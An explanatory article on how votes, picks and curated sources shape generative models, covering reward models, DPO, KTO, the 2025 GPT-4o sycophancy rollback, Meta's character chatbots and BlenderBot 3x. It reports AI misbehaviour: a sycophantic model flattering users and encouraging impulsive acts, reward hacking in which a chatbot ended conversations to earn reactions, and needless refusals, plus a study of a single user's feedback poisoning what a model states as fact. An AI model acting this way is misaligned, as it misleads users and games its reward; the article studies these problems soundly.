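# Votes, Picks and Curated Sources as Guidance for Generative Models, and How Reliable They Are

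## What is a human feedback signal, and how does it reach a model?

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other media. A human feedback signal is any recorded human judgement that a developer uses to train such a model or to choose between models. Some of these judgements come from annotators whom developers pay to compare answers, but many more come from people who made them for other purposes.

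The simplest signal is a vote, a judgement for or against a single item. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, notices that the oven temperature is missing and presses thumbs-down. An upvote on a forum comment is also a vote. A pick is a user's choice of one output from several that a model generated for the same prompt. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes a common case in which a user of the image generator Midjourney types a prompt, gets four pictures and asks for one in higher resolution. A curated source is a body of text that people select and edit to a standard, such as an encyclopedia. When an editor deletes an unsourced paragraph from Wikipedia, the deletion changes text that a developer may later use to train a model, even though the editor has not rated a model.

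### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback, such as a rating or a comparison, requires the user to stop and judge. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement although the user did not offer it as one. Enlarging a picture in Midjourney is implicit feedback, since the user probably wants the picture and has no interest in grading the other three. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists signals of both sorts. Users gave explicit feedback through thumbs, "love" reactions and written comments, and implicit feedback by whether they carried on chatting within ten minutes of a reply.

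Implicit feedback costs users no effort, so it accumulates quickly, but it is harder to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the difficulty as a product. Take copying as the signal, and let each term be 0 or 1:

copied = liked × acted

A copy shows that the user liked the answer. The absence of a copy shows very little, because a satisfied user may have read the answer and left. Satisfied users also copy some kinds of answer more often than others. Suppose that 80% of users like a factual answer and 80% like a consoling one, but half of the satisfied users copy the factual answer and only one in twenty copies the consoling one. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%, and a developer who treated copying as approval would rate two equally popular answers ten to one. Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating,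 for every answer, the chance that a user likes it and the chance that a user acts. They tested the correction, which is exact only if the estimates are right, on copies simulated from explicit ratings, which is an easier test than a real log.

A user's next message is another signal, since it may rephrase the question, correct the answer or ask for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to use such messages from chat logs and got mixed results. The content of the feedback helped on short questions that researchers had designed, but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute part of the problem to using models as judges. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the user's follow-up message and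 once without it. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the message and 70% without; a small one did so in 53% and 26%. Yet when another model compared the two revisions, it tended to choose the one made without feedback. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, this judge chose it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

These percentages are rough, because a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Feedback helped there too, raising the share of problems fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. The experiment tested the repair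 of single answers, not the training of a model on many users' complaints. A developer would have to discard much of the feedback before training on it, because by an automated filter's estimate only 48% of the real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is stating a new requirement, which other users may not share, rather than pointing out a fault in the recipe.

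### How developers build and tune a model

Developers of language models begin with pretraining, in which they show the model a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns high probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens before it. Image generators similarly start by learning to produce pictures like those in a large collection. A pretrained language model produces fluent text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base outputs George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, outputs Bush's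 name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. But writing ideal answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there is no single right answer to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Preference tuning uses these judgements to make the model more likely to produce outputs that people preferred. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early landmark, used human labellers' comparisons between outputs as a reward to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3, and called the resulting models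 InstructGPT.

Preference tuning is now one of three parts of model tuning, according to Lambert, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. He says preference tuning mostly governs style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and improves ability to a lesser extent.

### Three routes from a judgement to a model

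People's judgements can influence a model by determining what enters its training data. Wikipedia's editors influence models this way, and so do Midjourney's users. Ferbach and colleagues note that the image collection JourneyDB contains only pictures that somebody had asked to enlarge. A model trained on the collection therefore gets neither the rejected pictures nor any record of how close they came to being chosen.

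A judgement can instead supply the reward in tuning. The developer converts votes or comparisons into a score for each output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company weights and combines reward signals from various sources, and an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals.

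A judgement can also decide which output, or which version of a model, the developer keeps. In best-of-n selection, a program generates n outputs for one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers choose between versions with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new model while others stay on the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests. Meta typically gave each version 10% of its traffic and measured the results for a week. Selection doesn't change the chosen model's parameters, but ratings that are never used in training can still determine which model millions of people use.

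### From comparisons to scores

To use comparisons as a reward, a developer needs a number for each answer, and people have supplied only statements that one answer beats another. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B). The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

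where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If people prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's lead must be ln 3, about 1.10. Only the lead has meaning: adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction. The 75% may also hide different facts. Three quarters of people might always want A, or everyone might want A on three occasions out of four, and the formula gives the same lead in both cases.

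A reward model extends such scores to answers that nobody has compared. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place one that outputs a single number. They then fit it to a collection of comparisons by minimising, on average,

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

When the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.10 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.29. When the rejected answer has that lead, the loss is 1.39, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other. If people disagree, the gap stops growing at a finite size. With 75 votes for A and 25 for B, the average loss is lowest when A leads by exactly ln 3, because a larger lead would reduce the loss on the 75 votes by less than it would increase the loss on the 25. The formula extends to picks from a set, where Ferbach and colleagues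 take the probability that a user picks an output as exp(r) for that output divided by the sum of exp(r) over the set.

### Reward against distance from the starting model

Tuning a language model for the highest possible reward model score tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to the sort of answers that people compared. It may give high scores to very different answers for no good reason. Nie and colleagues report what looks like an instance in a deployed product. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts by the reward model's scoring, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. In the A/B test, however, a measure of how much active users engaged with it fell by 2.9%. Meta's team concluded that they had optimised too hard and afterwards kept that win rate below 65%. One failed version is thin evidence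 for that exact limit, but a drop in engagement is what one would expect from optimising too hard.

The standard safeguard is a penalty on distance. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which is to choose the tuned model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the tuned model's outputs. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing and grows as the tuned model becomes more different from the original. The developer chooses the penalty weight β. The penalty keeps the model within the range of outputs where the reward model is accurate, and it also prevents the model from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

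This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(r / β).

If the starting model gives answers A and B equal probability and A has a lead of ln 3, the tuned model's odds of giving A over B are exp(ln 3 / β), or 3 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, which matches the split among the voters. With a weight of 0.5, the split is 90% to 10%. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives B, even though a quarter of the voters preferred it. The votes are the same in each case, so the developer's choice of weight determines how strongly they affect the model.

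Producing A every time instead of half the time raises the average reward by 0.55 and the divergence by ln 2, or about 0.69. At weight 1 the divergence penalty is therefore larger than the gain, while at weight 0.1 it is only 0.07, which is small compared with the gain.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives A only 10%, a weight of 1 raises A to 25%, so the tuned model still mostly produces the answer that most people rejected. At a weight of 0.5, the two answers are equally likely. These figures describe the mathematical optimum, which actual training only approximates, so we shouldn't expect to measure 59,000 to 1 in a real chatbot.

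### Learning without a separate reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. The exact solution above ties each answer's score to the ratio of its new and old probabilities, so one can run it backwards and read a score off the language model itself: β times the logarithm of that ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt the extra term cancels. Writing "new" and "old" for the probabilities, the loss on a pair becomes

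−ln σ( β ln[new(preferred)/old(preferred)] − β ln[new(rejected)/old(rejected)] ).

This is the reward model's loss with the implied scores put in. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger the more wrongly the model ranks the two. At its optimum, DPO reaches the same 59,000 to 1 as in the example. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, and found it at least as effective as the reinforcement learning it replaced.

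DPO needs pairs, and a thumbs-down on a chatbot answer comes alone. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method for single labels. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let g be the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and let z be the tuned model's overall drift from its starting point, in KL terms. The loss on one label is then

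λ × [1 − σ(β(g − z))] for a thumbs-up, and λ × [1 − σ(β(z − g))] for a thumbs-down,

where λ is a weight that the developer can set separately for good and bad labels. The drift z stands in for the missing second answer. If tuning raised the probability of approved answers in some crude way that moved the whole model, z would rise along with g and the loss would not improve, so the model has to pick up what distinguishes the approved answers. Computing z properly is slow, and Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from answers that they pair with the wrong prompts, which is cheap and somewhat biased. The λ weights handle lopsided data. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, the recommended setting counts each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily.

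The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a label that sharply contradicts the model's current behaviour barely changes the model. This protects against mistaken clicks, but it can also mean that correct labels on hard examples have little effect.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. But most of the training labels came from comparisons that the researchers had split into one good and one bad example, so the results are weak evidence of how KTO performs on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. A closer test kept just one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The model tuned with KTO on this data won 63% of contests against reference answers, and the one tuned with DPO on full pairs won 60%, each give or take nearly four points. KTO therefore did at least about as well as DPO, which is encouraging for anyone who has only thumbs ratings.

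### The same votes by different routes

The worked example also shows how the routes differ in strength. Assume again that people prefer A 75% of the time, that the starting model produces A and B equally often, and that training and scoring work perfectly.

| What the developer does | Setting | Share of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains once, only on outputs that people picked | one pick from 2 | 62.5% |
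| | one pick from 4 | 69% |
| | one pick from very many | 75% |
| Tunes for reward with a KL penalty | β = 1 | 75% |
| | β = 0.5 | 90% |
| | β = 0.1 | 99.998% |
| Uses best-of-n selection with a reward model | n = 2 | 75% |
| | n = 4 | 94% |
| | n = 10 | 99.9% |

Retraining on picks from very large sets gives the same result as tuning with a weight of β = 1, an equivalence that Ferbach and colleagues proved in general. Filtering data is therefore a mild form of preference tuning, even when the people compiling the data don't intend it. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, a reward model scores A higher every time, even if people choose B over A a quarter of the time, so B survives only when all n outputs are B. The size of the majority has no effect. If people preferred A by 51% to 49%, best-of-4 would still produce A 94% of the time, while tuning with β = 0.1 would produce it about 60% of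 the time.

Deployed systems combine these routes. Meta's team generated several candidate replies to real users' messages, kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold, and added it to the data for the next round of fine-tuning. The main score came from Bradley–Terry reward models fitted to trained annotators' comparisons. The team also experimented with five signals from users' behaviour and ended up using two of them to help choose training replies: predictions of whether the user would continue the chat and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and regard using them in reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem. Users' thumbs-ups therefore played a minor part in training these models, while users' behaviour in A/B tests was the main measure of whether a new version had succeeded.

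### Three questions about reliability

The arithmetic so far assumes that the 75% is reliable. But the judgements may not be consistent. Different people might give different verdicts, and the same person might give a different one next week. Some disagreement is noise, random error that shrinks in the average as votes accumulate, and some reflects real differences in taste, which more votes won't remove.

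Even people who agree perfectly may be judging something other than what the developer wants to measure. Meta's team filtered out comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, to stop the reward model from learning to score those features instead of quality. This kind of error pushes votes in one direction, so collecting more of them makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the error.

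Someone may also manipulate the signal deliberately. Averaging protects against careless voters better than against determined ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on research models that feedback from a single ordinary user could change what a tuned model presented as fact.

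## How much do thumbs up and down change a deployed chatbot?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had some 500 million users a week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the new model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. For example, it fed people's anger and doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

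OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The second, published on 2 May, was more specific. The update had combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past chats and fresher data. One was the new reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

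Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the employees who chat with each new model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable test results, despite these employees' concerns, and later described that decision as wrong.

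OpenAI's evidence does not show how much the thumbs reward changed the model's behaviour. It may have caused most of the change or only a little of it. Isolating its effect would require an ablation, in which the developer trains the same model again without the thumbs reward and compares the two. OpenAI published no ablation, and it did not give the weight of the thumbs reward or the size of the differences in its A/B tests. The role of thumbs ratings before the change is also unclear, because the April account describes them as a regular part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the May account calls the thumbs reward an addition. Press accounts tended to simplify the cause. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), for instance, went further than OpenAI's evidence in reporting that the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons.

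### How an added reward flips a choice

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a user asks about a weak business plan, and that the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores the candid answer 1.0 higher, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1.5 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of w, then

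candid answer's lead = 1.0 − 1.5w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w exceeds two thirds, and the tuned model's behavior can change abruptly around that point. This happens, for example, under the tuning formula from the previous section with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often. At w = 0.6, the candid answer scores 0.1 higher, and the tuned model gives it 73% of the time. At w = 0.8, it scores 0.2 lower, and its share falls to 12%.

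Two changes can also pass separate tests but fail when combined. If the thumbs have a weight of 0.6, the candid answer stays ahead by 0.1. If the only change is another new signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.2, the candid answer stays ahead by 0.8. With both changes, it trails by 0.1, and the model gives the flattering answer 73% of the time. OpenAI described this sort of interaction, although nobody outside the company can check whether its numbers looked like these.

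An A/B test might not catch the problem, because users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in the test too. The newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. A paid annotator has nothing invested in a stranger's business plan, but the person who wrote it may want to hear that it is good. This explanation is a conjecture, and a later section covers experiments on whether people prefer flattery.

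### A live test of the weight

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closer to providing the missing ablation. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a "love" reaction. They then tuned three versions of a deployed chatbot, with no, moderate or high weight on this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

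Love reactions increased with the weight. The researchers read the replies and found that the signal had mainly changed the model's personality. They also found reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the developer did not intend. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often leave a heart on a friendly goodbye.

Since users did not choose their version, this is good evidence that the weight on a user signal changes how people react to a deployed chatbot. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot improved, because the researchers measured the same love reactions they had trained the model to attract. A love reaction counts the same whether the user gave it for a better answer or a well-timed goodbye.

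### What OpenAI has said since

In its May account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a release. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, as opposed to whether people liked an answer in the moment. It is unclear from this wording whether thumbs up and down now carry less weight or are only used differently.

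OpenAI's use of user feedback seems to have gone well beyond thumbs. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the newspaper that the company called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. The Journal also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned user signals in an internal memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) dates that memo, a call for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, to the start of December. If both reports are right, OpenAI was still interested in such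 signals seven months after the rollback.

### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta published far more detail about its chat characters in the March 2026 paper CharacterFlywheel. Nie and colleagues built fifteen versions of the model. They tested the first seven mostly inside the company before the public launch in July 2024, and deployed the other eight to users by April 2025.

The week-long A/B tests of the deployed versions measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of the week's measuring periods in which a user engaged, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the total engagement per user, counting only users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

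Votes can account for only a small part of these gains, since the main reward was fitted to trained annotators' comparisons. Some of the gains came from pictures. Letting the characters make them on request increased breadth by 1.7%, and the next version, in which characters could also send pictures unprompted, added another 2.1% alongside other changes. What users wrote also helped as training prompts, whether or not they had rated anything. When the team ran reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of those of earlier versions, depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher.

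The team also tried to use votes more directly, through classifiers that predict the user's reaction from the conversation and the latest reply. In a small study, the thumbs-up and continued-chat classifiers ranked the chatbot's successive versions much as the annotator-based reward model did, which suggests that they measure something useful. But Nie and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were unsafe to use directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the user data had four biases.

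One problem is when users vote. They often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, only to the concrete answer that followed. For example, someone planning a trip may not vote on "How many days do you have?" but approve of the itinerary, even though the itinerary is good because the model asked. A classifier trained on these votes scored clarifying questions low and wordy answers high. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where the characters exchange thanks and say good night, so the classifier learned to reward pleasantries. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, and it is also consistent with the needless goodbyes in the love-reaction experiment.

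The proportions of positive and negative reactions also differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier could make good predictions by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. The classifiers also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat. A satisfied user is more likely to give a thumbs-up whatever the model writes next, which makes the prediction accurate but of little use for improving the reply.

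### The failed twelfth version

The twelfth version was a further reason for caution. Its engagement depth fell in the A/B test, although it had a high win rate under the reward models trained on conversations with the public. Before the test, Meta's other group of reward models, trained on internal conversations, had scored it above its predecessor on only 43.7% of prompts. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two groups as a warning sign.

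The fall in depth more likely reflects a real decline among existing users than an influx of occasional ones. The depth measure leaves out people who never engage, so a version that attracted many occasional users could lower the average without shortening anyone's chats, but breadth rose by only 0.05% in this test.

Emojis are a less convincing explanation. Their use jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions, and Meta cut it back afterwards, but the eleventh version was among the most successful, with an 18.2% gain in depth. Not all such habits come from the reward, either. In a separate experiment, the team removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, apparently because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

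The failure was not a direct test of thumbs up and down. But if optimising too hard against carefully collected annotator comparisons can backfire, noisier user signals need at least as much care. This is why Meta uses them only to help rank candidate replies.

Ranking limits the damage because a program that draws k replies from a model and keeps one cannot make any reply more than k times as common in the selected data as in the model's ordinary output. With four draws, a flattering sign-off that the model writes 1% of the time can reach at most 4%, however highly a classifier scores it. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty has no comparable limit. The protection weakens with repetition, since a second round of selection could raise the 4% to nearly 16%, so a developer still has to watch for slow drift from version to version.

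### Engagement and quality

People may spend longer with a chatbot because they enjoy its replies, or because they need several attempts to get what they asked for. Engagement figures don't show which, so Meta's other measurements are useful too.

These are mixed. The rate at which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. Needless refusals on users' messages fell from over 20% to under 5% by the fifteenth. On standard tests of ability, however, the seventh version did worse than the Llama model from which Meta had built it:

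| Test | Llama 70B | Seventh version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

The public's thumbs up and down cannot have caused these losses, because Meta finished the seventh version before the public launch. The losses are better explained by tuning a general model for social chat, and they may be acceptable for a character that nobody asks to write programs. A developer who looked only at the engagement figures would not notice them.

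Tone is harder to interpret. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the fifteen versions, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. It may be one, but we would also expect more positive replies from a model drifting towards flattery, and none of the response metrics the team lists measures flattery. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people would still be glad of the conversations months later.

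### BlenderBot 3x and the accuracy of thumbs

Developers had run into some of these problems before ChatGPT existed. In August 2022 Meta opened a research chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to adults in the United States and invited them to rate its messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues used the results to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, and checked how reliable the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

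Nearly a third of users gave some feedback, but they rated fewer than 5% of the bot's messages. A user who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge samples of the same messages and took the majority verdict:

| What the user did | Share of messages that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 70.5% |
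| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers approved of about 49% of the messages that users disliked, when the four reasons for disliking them are weighted by how often users gave each one. A thumbs-down is still informative, because it raises the chance that crowdworkers call a message bad from 17.5% to about 51%, while a thumbs-up lowers it only to about 10%. Crowdworkers are not always right either, since the user knew better what they wanted from the conversation.

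Xu and colleagues classed just over a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in them, a cut-off they admitted was fairly arbitrary. Ratings in these conversations were less reliable, but crowdworkers still approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations. Much of the feedback from people who were testing or insulting the bot was apparently sincere.

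To deal with the rest, the researchers removed all feedback from some users. They trained a classifier on part of the feedback, had it predict the remaining ratings, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every rating. They then discarded a user's feedback if the share of that user's ratings that disagreed with the predictions was above a threshold.

The filter modestly raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on public thumbs, from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels, roughly a quarter of the number of public thumbs, reached 88.8%. Adding the filtered thumbs to those labels raised accuracy slightly, to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labeled the test data, which favors the model trained on their labels. The filter can't distinguish trolls from honest people with unusual taste, since both often disagree with the majority, and it would remove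 honest users if trolls were the majority.

How Xu and colleagues used the ratings mattered more than which users they removed. They compared several methods on a version with 3 billion parameters, using a reward model to estimate the share of good replies. Training the chatbot directly on users' thumbs raised the share from 83.3% to 85.1%, but the replies became less similar to answers written by experts. The share rose to 89.5% when they first trained a reward model on the thumbs and used it to label the bot's messages. This reward model could label the messages that nobody had rated, which made up more than 95% of the total, and it reduced the effect of some mistaken ratings.

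The full-sized BlenderBot 3x also did better with people. Crowdworkers called 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. In public use, the share of messages given a thumbs-up rose from 2.1% to 3.5%, and the share given a thumbs-down fell from 1.6% to 1.4%, though this covers only 957 conversations. These gains can't be credited to thumbs alone, because the final training also used crowdworker labels and safety data. In the smaller experiments, a model that learned from predicted thumbs was no safer than before. In the most hostile conversations, its replies were safe 59.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original, until the researchers added training aimed specifically at safety.

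Meta's character team later also applied people's judgements to its chatbot through a reward model, but the team relied more on paid annotators than on the public.

### What users notice and models miss

So far the case for user feedback looks weak, but thumbs are the least informative thing that a user can offer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, whose September 2026 study found that written follow-ups helped models to repair their answers, also tested how much of the benefit depends on detail. They gave the large and the small model different amounts of information about the errors planted in the corrupted answers:

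| What the model learned about the error | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down corresponds at best to the second row, which gives the large model about a third of the benefit of a full correction. Real users' votes probably help less, because the simulated user in this experiment was a model that had planted the error and so was never mistaken.

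The researchers also argue that users provide something that models cannot provide for themselves. To test this, they had the large model compare pairs of revisions, only one of which had removed the planted error. It chose correctly in 88% of cases when it could fix the error unaided, but in 72% when it needed a user's feedback to fix it. When judging others' answers, the model was therefore more likely to miss the kinds of error that it could not fix on its own. If this holds generally, a developer who replaces users with a model as judge will lose the most useful feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit of users' messages to carry over to training, and cite two projects that train models on them, by Jin and colleagues (2025) and by Buening and colleagues (2026).

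In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a stricter form of such training, in which a model learns every night from the reactions to its day's work. The experiments used small models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, and simulated users. In the main experiment, a model tried to buy products in a simulated shop, and a judge decided which attempts the model should learn from. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on held-out tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. Most of this improvement came from learning to complete a purchase at all, so it wasn't a broad gain in ability.

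Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge, giving it the request and the user's reaction but not the outcome. The judge often mistook politeness for success. One simulated shopper wanted loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the judge recorded a complete success. Three of five models collapsed after a single night, having learned from one to three such failures.

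A stricter judge first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It rejected doubtful reactions but kept everything else the user said, which the BlenderBot filter would have discarded. In recorded conversations, it mistook 1% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 16%. With this judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of models trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though the judge let few errors through. Kongsilp links the decline to the judge accepting only clear approval, which left the models with little to learn from.

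Reading users' reactions carefully did not help when the users didn't know whether the agent had succeeded. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer saw the conversation but not the database where the agent was supposed to change a booking or an order. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed, even though the customer had thanked the agent.

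## What do forum upvotes measure, and what do models learn from them?

Forum votes differ from thumbs on a chatbot because people cast them on one another's writing, usually without a model in mind. On Reddit, users post links, questions and pictures to topical communities called subreddits, and other users vote each post and comment up or down. An item's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, works much the same way, except that the person who asked can accept one answer. Developers have used such scores to choose training text and to build comparisons for reward models.

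### Votes as a filter on training text

OpenAI built WebText, the training data for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept a page only if the link had at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for points from votes, and treated this as a sign that people had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. This was a low bar, because a new Reddit post starts with one point from its author and so needed only two more upvotes than downvotes. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained on the same links without the threshold, so we don't know how much the votes contributed.

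Later developers used votes less directly, through quality classifiers. These are small models that score a web page by how closely it resembles examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles. For GPT-3, OpenAI included WebText among the good examples. DataComp-LM, an open project from 2024, instead used high-scoring posts from a subreddit for simple explanations, together with a set of instructions and answers written mostly by other models. The Allen Institute for AI then took most of the pretraining text for its open model OLMo 2 from the resulting corpus. Reddit votes therefore still have some influence on which pages enter recent open corpora, even pages that nobody posted to Reddit.

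DataComp-LM found that these examples produced better models than more conventional reference text did, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. The instructions may account for much of the improvement, and a random sample of explanations from the same subreddit might have worked nearly as well as the high-scoring ones.

### Turning scores into comparisons

A raw score is a poor label for a comment's quality because a dull comment in a popular thread can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet subreddit, and early comments collect more than late ones. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by training a model, DialogRPT, to predict which of two replies to the same comment or post had received more feedback. The training loss has the same form as the one used for reward models.

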